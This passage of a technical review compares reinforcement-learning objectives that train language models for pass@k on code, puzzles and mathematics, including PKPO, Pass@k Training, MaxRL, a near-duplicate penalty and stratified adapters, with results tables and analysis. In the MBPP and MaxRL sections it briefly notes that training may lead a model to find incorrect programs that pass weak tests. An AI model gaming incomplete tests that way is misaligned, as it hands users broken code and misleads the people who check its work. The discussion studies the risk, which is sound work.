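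The Llama figures must contain noise of a point or two. After ordinary training, Llama's pass@2 was 67.45 percent, only 0.07 points above its pass@1, but its pass@4 was 69.22 percent. On a true pass@k curve, each further sample adds no more than the one before, so going from two samples to four could have added at most 0.14 points. Differences of a point or two in the table therefore mean little, but the gains at pass@16 are several times larger.

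### Hard puzzles on which ordinary training stalled

In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. Walder and Karkhanis trained models on four fifths of the benchmark's easy public subset until progress stopped, and tested them on the rest. Even these puzzles were very hard for the models. The table shows averages of three runs. The share of training puzzles solved counts any puzzle the model solved at least once during training.

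| Model and objective | Training puzzles solved | Test pass@1 | Test pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, single attempts | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k = 16 (Tang's method) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single attempts | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 8 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, k = 16 (Tang's method) | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

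Here ordinary training stalled, while PKPO reached a pass@1 roughly nine or more times as high, without trading one measure for another. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration, because a model trained for the joint success of its samples finds solutions that a model trained the ordinary way never tries.

The gradient formula does not fully explain such a large difference. When nearly every puzzle has a pass rate close to zero, pass@8 training gives them all about the same weight, just as ordinary training does. Larger steps do not explain it either, because a lone pass among 16 samples gets a credit of 0.5 from PKPO and 1 from the ordinary leave-one-out baseline. The two remaining differences are that PKPO stops training on the few puzzles the model has already learned, and that it does not penalize failed attempts, which may keep the model from abandoning unusual approaches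 early. Tang's method shares both features but did far worse, which suggests that the steadier gradient is also necessary, though the experiment did not separate these causes. The puzzles are not programming problems, and the coding results show no comparable effect.

### Starting with a large k and ending with k = 1

Since PKPO works for any k up to n, k can change during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps, then with k = 1. The resulting model did no worse at k = 1 than a model trained only on single attempts, and it did better at every larger k they measured.

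The order makes sense given the weights. Training with k = 8 raises the pass rates of hard problems but gives little incentive to push them beyond about 30 or 40 percent. Switching to k = 1 restores that incentive. It is less certain that the gains at large k would survive a much longer second stage, because that stage is ordinary training, which tends to narrow the model's outputs.

### Pass@k Training

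In August 2025, Chen, Qin and colleagues at ByteDance and Renmin University of China applied the idea to GRPO-style training in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*. Their first and simplest version divided the answers to a problem into groups of k, gave each group the reward of its best answer, and standardized the group rewards as GRPO standardizes individual ones. Every answer then received its group's advantage. This version needs many samples, since 32 answers make only eight groups of four. The next version drew 32 overlapping groups at random from the same 32 answers and gave each answer the sum of its groups' advantages. It matched the first version's results with a quarter of the samples, but pass@k dropped sharply at one point in training.

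The final version replaces the random groups with an exact average over all of them. If c of n answers are correct, the average group reward is the familiar estimate of pass@k:

m = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Its standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). A correct answer makes every group it belongs to a success, so its advantage is

(1 − m) / s

A wrong answer belongs to some successful groups and some failed ones, and its advantage is the average over them:

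(1 − m − C(n − c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)) / s

With eight samples and k = 4, this compares with PKPO as follows.

| Passes out of 8 | PKPO, credit of a pass | Pass@k Training, advantage of a pass | Pass@k Training, advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.29 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.14 | +0.28 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.06 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
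| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike PKPO, Pass@k Training discourages failures, and its advantages sum to zero within each group. Takashiro and colleagues showed that, apart from the division by s, these advantages are proportional to those they derived for PKPO's correction. Dividing by s restores some weight to problems on which nearly every group succeeds or nearly every group fails.

Chen and colleagues measured a problem's influence on training by summing the absolute values of its answers' advantages. With 32 sampled answers per problem, this total is highest under GRPO when half are correct. Under Pass@k Training, it peaked when a quarter were correct, which is where their formulas put the peak for k = 4. For k = 8, the formulas put it at four correct answers out of 32. A larger k also makes the advantages smaller and slows training, but raising the learning rate made up for this.

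Because a wrong answer can benefit from a correct one in its group, the team tested whether the gains came merely from rewarding some wrong answers. They flipped the rewards of 10, 30 or 50 percent of the wrong answers in ordinary training. Performance got worse as they flipped more, so random reward errors did not reproduce the group objective's gains.

The experiments covered puzzles, mathematics and questions about images, but not code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in Enigmata, a collection of text puzzles.

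| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 | pass@k | Qwen2.5-32B, pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Single attempts | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then single attempts | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The two-stage schedule, like PKPO's falling k, gave the best result for both models. It more than doubled the smaller model's pass@1 compared with ordinary training. Much of that gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 was 1.2 percent after ordinary training, 14.0 after Pass@k Training and 96.9 after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8 percent on those puzzles with ordinary training alone, and its overall gain from the two stages was only 1.6 points. This looks like the ARC-AGI-1 result on a smaller scale. The objective matters most where ordinary training fails on a type of problem that the model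 can learn.

### Partial credit and samples from an older model

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) at JetBrains trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 of the easier CodeContests problems. They sampled eight programs per problem and used the share of tests passed as the reward.

Bagirov and colleagues chose partial credit because pass-or-fail training had made the model worse. On held-out CodeContests problems, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward lowered pass@1 from 21.1 to 9.2 percent and pass@128 from 54.1 to 22.7 percent. When the reward was the share of tests passed, pass@1 rose to 25.7 percent and pass@128 fell only to 51.6 percent. The collapse under the pass-or-fail reward probably reflects the settings of the JetBrains run, since GRPO with that kind of reward had improved the same model in the CodeRL+ experiments. The paper's conclusion that graded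 rewards are crucial is therefore too strong.

Their main contribution is a correction for samples that are slightly out of date because training takes several steps on one batch. Ordinary training corrects each sample by ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For max@k, the unit is a subset of k programs, so the correct factor is the product of all k ratios. Computing this exactly for every subset would take far too long. Bagirov and colleagues instead write each ratio as 1 + δ and keep only the first-order terms:

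ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_k ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k

For ratios of 1.10, 1.10, 0.95 and 1.00, the product is 1.1495 and the approximation is 1.15. The approximation is good as long as the model has changed little since it wrote the programs. Such sums are easy to add up over all subsets, so the method remains fast.

The table shows max@128, the share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs, for the untrained model and several training methods. The Tang-style method gives credit only to the best program in the group, and the credit is that program's reward minus the next-best reward.

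| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | LiveBench | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.619 |
| Tang-style | 0.678 | 0.557 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.546 |
| PKPO-style | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.227 | 0.200 | 0.484 |
| Same objective as PKPO, standardized as in GRPO | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.673 |
| With the correction for older samples | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.278 | 0.255 | 0.710 |

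The corrected method was significantly better than the next-best trained model on four of the five sets. It also raised the average reward of a single program on all five, for example from 0.266 to 0.338 on LiveCodeBench. But on CodeContests, the best of 128 programs improved by less than a point over the untrained model.

The PKPO-style method fell below the untrained model on every set, which contrasts with Walder and Karkhanis's own results. They had drawn 16 samples per problem instead of eight and measured success with up to 16 attempts instead of 128. With the same objective, standardizing the rewards as in GRPO gave better results on all five sets. This agrees with Takashiro and colleagues' argument that credits should average to zero.

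The new objective's benefit over ordinary training is harder to determine. An appendix lists runs labeled only "RL", apparently GRPO with the same partial-credit reward. With three updates per batch, these runs reached a max@128 of 0.608 on LiveCodeBench after one pass through the data and 0.627 after four. The corrected method reached 0.616 after one pass.

Max@128 also includes partial credit, so it can be higher than the share of problems solved. Before training, the best of 128 programs passed an average of 71 percent of the tests on CodeContests, but the model solved only 54 percent of the problems. Some of the gain may therefore come from easy tests, as with other uses of partial credit.

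## 2026: Tests of the set-based objectives and their alternatives

Training for pass@k rewards a group of programs if any of them works, even if they are all nearly identical. In May 2026, Le Bronnec and colleagues measured how alike such programs become. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on programming problems from MBPP, CodeContests and a cleaned version of TACO. The reward depended only on whether a program passed its tests. They compared ordinary training with the centered version of Tang's method and with PKPO, both aimed at pass@10, and then tried a penalty for near-duplicate programs.

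### Measuring near-duplicates

JPlag, a code plagiarism detector, converts programs into tokens that stand for language constructs and looks for matching stretches. Renaming variables or rewriting comments therefore barely affects its similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1. JPlag gave a score of 1.00 to two functions that differed mainly in their variable names, while a count of shared words gave 0.45. Le Bronnec and colleagues define the diversity of a set of programs as 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs.

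They drew 200 programs per test problem and compared each trained model with its untrained version. The 915 test problems and three models gave 2,745 comparisons per method.

| Training | Diversity rose (% of comparisons) | Diversity fell (%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.1 | 57.2 | −0.046 |
| Tang's method | 66.9 | 32.4 | +0.123 |
| PKPO | 60.0 | 38.9 | +0.083 |
| Duplicate penalty | 77.4 | 22.6 | +0.298 |

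Ordinary training made programs more alike on most problems, though the average change was small. The two pass@k objectives usually made them less alike, although neither explicitly rewards variety.

### Penalizing duplicates

The penalty adds the diversity of a group to its reward:

R = (number of passing programs) + λ × (diversity of the group)

Each program's share of the second term is the group's diversity minus the diversity that would remain without that program. For example, suppose programs A and B are copies of each other and program C has a similarity of 0.2 to each. The average similarity is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47, so the diversity is 0.53. Without A it would be 0.80, and without C it would be 0. A and B therefore get −0.27 each, and C gets +0.53. The shares always sum to zero.

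The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of problems solved.

| Training | MBPP, pass@1 | pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1 | pass@10 | TACO, pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 88.0 | 17.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| Tang's method | 74.5 | 89.5 | 13.5 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| PKPO | 79.3 | 97.1 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 64.7 |
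| Duplicate penalty | 90.0 | 98.5 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 55.5 | 68.7 |

On MBPP, the penalty raised pass@10 from 88.0 percent with ordinary training to 98.5 percent. PKPO reached 97.1 percent, so the penalty's lead over it is only 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500. The difference in pass@1 is much larger. Both pass@k objectives lowered pass@1 on the two sets of contest problems for every model, while pass@1 with the penalty was never more than 0.3 points below ordinary training.

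The penalty gave the highest pass@10 in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set, and the highest pass@100 in seven. The clearest exception was Olmo on CodeContests, where PKPO reached a pass@100 of 45.0 percent and the penalty reached 41.2 percent.

The comparison somewhat favors the penalty. Le Bronnec and colleagues chose the learning rate that suited ordinary training and used it for every method, but they tuned the penalty's weight λ separately. Tang's method also drew ten programs per problem instead of 32, because it ties k to the number of samples.

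Training Qwen3-4B five times with each method showed how much the results vary by chance. On TACO's contest problems, pass@10 averaged 46.7 percent with the penalty, 42.3 with PKPO and 40.8 with ordinary training, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. The penalty's gain on MBPP is less dependable, because the averages were 97.3 with the penalty and 92.4 with PKPO, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 6.0 points.

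Some of the gain on MBPP may come from weak tests. The benchmark has only about three tests per problem, and a model that searches for unusual programs may find incorrect ones that pass. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B's passing programs had an average similarity of only 0.08, which is surprisingly low for beginners' tasks that often take a few lines. Le Bronnec and colleagues found no sign that the model was padding its programs, but they acknowledge that their method may exploit incomplete tests. Running the same programs on the larger test suites that Zhang used would show how much of the gain remains under stricter testing.

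### Why fewer duplicates could help

On a single problem, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, so variety alone does not improve it. On TACO, for example, Tang's method raised Qwen3-8B's diversity score to 0.52, compared with 0.34 after ordinary training, but its pass@10 was 10.5 points lower. The penalty can improve pass@k only by raising the pass rate on some problems.

The penalty could provide a training signal even when every program in a group fails. If 30 of 32 failed programs are copies of one greedy solution and the other two try other approaches, a reward for correctness gives no signal, whether it is for pass@1 or pass@k. The penalty makes the two unusual attempts more likely, and one of those approaches may eventually work. The pass@k objectives, by contrast, only change how much each problem counts.

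The penalty also counteracts ordinary training's tendency to favor the most common correct program, so the model may keep a second approach for problems where the first fails.

In experiments with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a bonus for more random token choices lowered pass@10 from 85.3 to 82.8 percent, while a penalty based on shared words raised it to 96.3 percent and the JPlag penalty raised it to 98.9 percent. Rewarding diversity without correctness made performance collapse. None of these experiments applied the penalty only to failed groups or only to passing programs, so the relative importance of the two explanations is unknown.

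### Maximum likelihood as a sum of pass@k objectives

Choosing a single k means deciding in advance how many attempts matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines all values of k instead. Its method, MaxRL, maximizes the average of log p over the training problems, where p is the pass rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p. Supervised learning usually uses maximum likelihood too, training the model to make the correct answers as probable as possible.

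The link to pass@k comes from the series for the logarithm:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

Here (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k. Differentiating each term gives

∇log p = Σ (1/k) ∇pass@k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To check this, recall that ∇pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p. Dividing by k leaves (1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, and these terms form a geometric series that adds up to ∇p/p, the derivative of log p. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum.

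With a limited number of samples, the whole series is out of reach. Stopping after T terms multiplies the ordinary gradient by

(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

The table compares this weight with those of the other objectives, with T and k both set to 16 and with large groups for GRPO.

| Pass rate | Ordinary | GRPO | Pass@16 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
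| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | almost 0 | 1.1 |

MaxRL emphasizes hard problems about as strongly as pass@16 training does, but the weight it gives a problem never falls below 1. Training can therefore keep improving the model on problems it already solves half the time.

REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the passing programs and divides by the number of samples, N. MaxRL divides by the number of passes instead, and skips the problem if there are none. The gradient of the log-probability, averaged over passing programs, is ∇p/p, and at least one of N programs passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The product of these two quantities is the expected value of MaxRL's estimator. It equals the truncated gradient with T = N, so the estimator is unbiased for that objective. Extra samples only reduce noise in REINFORCE, but in MaxRL they also bring the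 objective closer to log p.

To reduce noise, the practical version subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by it:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / mean

If two of eight programs pass, MaxRL gives each pass an advantage of +3 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. If only one passes, MaxRL gives it +7. This version of MaxRL also skips groups in which no program passes, so its expected gradient exactly matches that of the objective with T = N − 1, where N is the group size.

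### How MaxRL compares with PKPO

Tajwar and colleagues compared the methods on mazes, using a model with 3 million parameters, and on GSM8K, using one with 360 million. In both cases they drew 128 samples per problem and set PKPO's k to 16. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | GSM8K, pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
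| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 |

MaxRL did better than PKPO even at pass@16, the measure PKPO was maximizing. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal. The weights are consistent with this explanation, because pass@16 training gives almost no weight to a problem once the model solves it a third of the time.

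They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat PKPO with k = 4, 8 and 16 on four mathematics benchmarks, and its lead was larger on the harder ones. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the untrained model and GRPO in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, GRPO's pass@1 peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

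On AIME 2025, with 4,096 attempts per question, the MaxRL model solved every question that either the untrained model or the GRPO model solved, and three more. This is weak evidence of new ability, because 4,096 random guesses would include the right answer to a question 98 percent of the time.

None of these experiments involved code. Tajwar and colleagues expect MaxRL to suit programming because tests can identify correct programs, but imperfect tests are a risk. If a model cannot solve a problem but 2 percent of its programs pass the tests anyway, MaxRL with 16 samples gives that problem about seven times the weight of one the model solves half the time. MaxRL also requires rewards of 0 or 1, so it would have to be changed to use partial credit.

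### Correcting PKPO's credits

Noise may also have hurt PKPO's results in these comparisons. Takashiro and colleagues reduced this noise in June 2026 by making each group's credits add up to zero.

PKPO subtracts the average credit of the other samples from each program's credit. It first recalculates the other samples' credits as if that program had never been sampled. Without this correction the gradient would be biased, because a program's credit depends on which programs it outscores, so the other samples' credits depend on that program's reward. The resulting advantage is the expected best reward in a group of k that contains the program, minus the expected best reward in a group of k drawn from the other samples.

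Suppose two of eight programs pass and k = 4. Any group containing a given pass succeeds, so the first quantity is 1. A group of four drawn from the other seven programs includes the remaining pass with probability 4/7, or 0.57, so the advantage of a pass is 0.43. For a failure, the two quantities are 5/7 and 6/7, so the advantage is −1/7, or −0.14. The advantages of the two passes and six failures sum to zero. On the same scale, PKPO gives 0.57 to a pass and 0 to a failure.

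Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for pass@2 on mathematics problems. At the end of training, an indirect measure of gradient variance on the Llama model was 77.4 percent lower than with PKPO. Average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks improved by 2.4 percent for Llama and 5.2 percent for Qwen. GRPO remained competitive when the number of attempts was very small. Le Bronnec and colleagues used PKPO's original credits in their code experiments, so the corrected version might narrow the gap between PKPO and the duplicate penalty.

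### Problems the model never solves

Even with a better estimator, training still requires a successful attempt. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, then trained the model on them with ordinary rewards and with pass@k objectives. Increasing k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

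Their main explanation is that when no attempt succeeds, neither objective provides a signal for raising the pass rate. They add that pass@k training gives some of the reward to failed attempts, which narrows the difference in reward between successful and failed attempts when successes are rare. This effect depends on the estimator, since PKPO gives failed attempts no credit.

PKPO's large gains on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles do not necessarily contradict this result, because Walder and Karkhanis did not restrict training to puzzles that the model had failed over many attempts. A pass@k objective can help a model learn more from rare successes, but only after the model has produced at least one.

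Qu and colleagues obtained those first successes by adding the beginning of a human-written solution to the prompt, much as StepCoder had done for code. They trained on each problem with and without this help. After training, the model solved more of the problems even without it. They did not test the method on code.

They also found that adding easier problems to the training set slowed progress on the hard ones. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the model quickly learned the easy one while progress on the hard one stalled. The effect was worse when the two problems were unrelated. The same kind of interference between problems can make pass@k training lower pass@1.

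### When pass@k training lowers pass@1

Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that pass@k training lowers average pass@1 when its gradient weights amplify problems whose improvement harms others. These weights are always positive, so a small training step could not lower average pass@1 if a small improvement on one problem never hurt another.

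Such a step might raise the pass rate of a hard problem from 5 to 6 percent and lower that of an easy one from 80 to 77 percent. Average pass@1 would fall from 42.5 to 41.5 percent, but average pass@8 would rise from 66.8 to 69.5 percent, because at least one of eight attempts at the easy problem would almost certainly succeed either way. The step would therefore improve the objective in training for pass@8 but worsen it in ordinary training.

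MaxRL would also favor this step, but it sets a much lower limit on how much the easy problem can lose. With T = 8, its weights are 6.7 for the hard problem and 1.25 for the easy one, so it favors a step only if the easy problem loses less than about 5 points for each point gained on the hard one. For pass@8 training, the corresponding limit is more than 50,000 points, so the objective does practically nothing to prevent losses on the easy problem until its pass rate has dropped much further.

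Barakat and colleagues suggest looking for such conflicts during training and adjusting the weights accordingly. This might work better than reducing k, which lowers the weight of every hard problem whether or not it conflicts with others.

### Pass@k as a diagnostic or an objective

These results support the broader objection that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but is a poor training objective. Measuring it over many attempts shows which problems a model can still solve and whether training is narrowing its range. As an objective, it gives no signal when every attempt fails and almost none once the model succeeds regularly. MaxRL and the duplicate penalty both achieved higher pass@k in most of their comparisons without optimizing pass@k for any single k.

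In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) argue that training should maximize pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, because users typically ask several times and look for an answer that works. This argument is strongest for code with good tests, which can pick out the working program automatically. It is much weaker when users accept the first answer or cannot tell which answer is right.

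Ordinary training can also lose to another method on the measure it optimizes, so such a loss does not count against pass@k objectives alone. In the MaxRL experiments, ordinary training optimized pass@1 but ended with a lower pass@1 than MaxRL. How well an objective works depends on both what it rewards and whether training can find improvements. On code, the evidence against pass@k objectives is mixed. In Le Bronnec and colleagues' experiments, PKPO usually improved pass@100 over ordinary training, with some loss of pass@1 on contest problems.

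### One sample from each of several policies

All these methods draw their attempts independently from one policy, so even a model that can produce several approaches may repeat the same one. If a policy divides its probability equally among five approaches, five samples cover all five only 3.84 percent of the time.

In November 2026, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, changed this by training k policies together and drawing one sample from each. The policies share one frozen language model, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that modifies the model's behavior. If policy i solves a problem with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

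1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

The result now depends on how the successes are distributed among the policies. For a given average pass rate, it is lowest when all the pᵢ are equal, as they are when all samples are drawn independently from one policy.

In the earlier example, 60 percent of problems need a greedy algorithm and the rest need dynamic programming, but the model cannot tell which. With two attempts, the best single policy chooses the greedy algorithm 60 percent of the time and solves 76 percent of the problems. Two policies with one attempt each solve all of them if one always uses the greedy algorithm and the other always uses dynamic programming.

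During training, each policy writes one answer. If m of the k answers are correct, the method picks one correct answer at random and gives it an advantage of 1 − m/k. The other answers get 0. When the policies are identical, the method follows MaxRL's gradient without the pass@1 term, which is the sum of (1/j)∇pass@j from j = 2 to k.

The table compares five adapters with a single adapter that uses the same training rule and also gets five attempts. Each figure is the average of three runs. For the five adapters, pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt from each.

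| Task | One policy, pass@1 | pass@5 | Five policies, pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming an equation from three digits | 93.4 | 95.5 | 32.5 | 99.7 |
| Deducing who lies and who tells the truth | 56.8 | 90.6 | 39.8 | 93.2 |
| Four-by-four Sudoku | 40.9 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 80.3 |
| Grade-school word problems | 52.1 | 85.5 | 56.6 | 90.4 |

(The equation task used five small separate networks instead of adapters.)

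The policies specialized. When each adapter gave its most likely answer, 44.0 percent of the Sudoku puzzles were solved by exactly one of the five adapters, and only 6.0 percent by all five. Choosing an adapter at random for each attempt gave worse results than using each one once. On Sudoku, a single adapter with five times as many parameters did no better than one of the usual size, and five adapters trained separately did worse than five trained together. Extra parameters explain more of the gain on the lying puzzles, where the larger single adapter reached 92.5 percent.

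Specialization also makes the system less flexible. On Sudoku, five samples from the best single adapter solved at most 48 percent of the puzzles, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary policy. Someone who can test only one answer would usually do better with the ordinary policy. The specialized policies' advantage on Sudoku shrank from about 6 points with five policies to 2.2 with eight. Both measures improved only on the word problems, but there the single policy's training had collapsed in two of three runs, and Mahajan and colleagues used versions saved before the collapse.

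They did not test the method on code. It might suit programming, since a programmer can use tests to choose among the policies' answers and many contest problems allow several plausible approaches. But a programmer may want to draw a hundred samples, and training a hundred adapters would take a lot of compute. Drawing twenty samples from each of five adapters is a possible compromise, though samples from the same adapter would again be independent and could duplicate one another.
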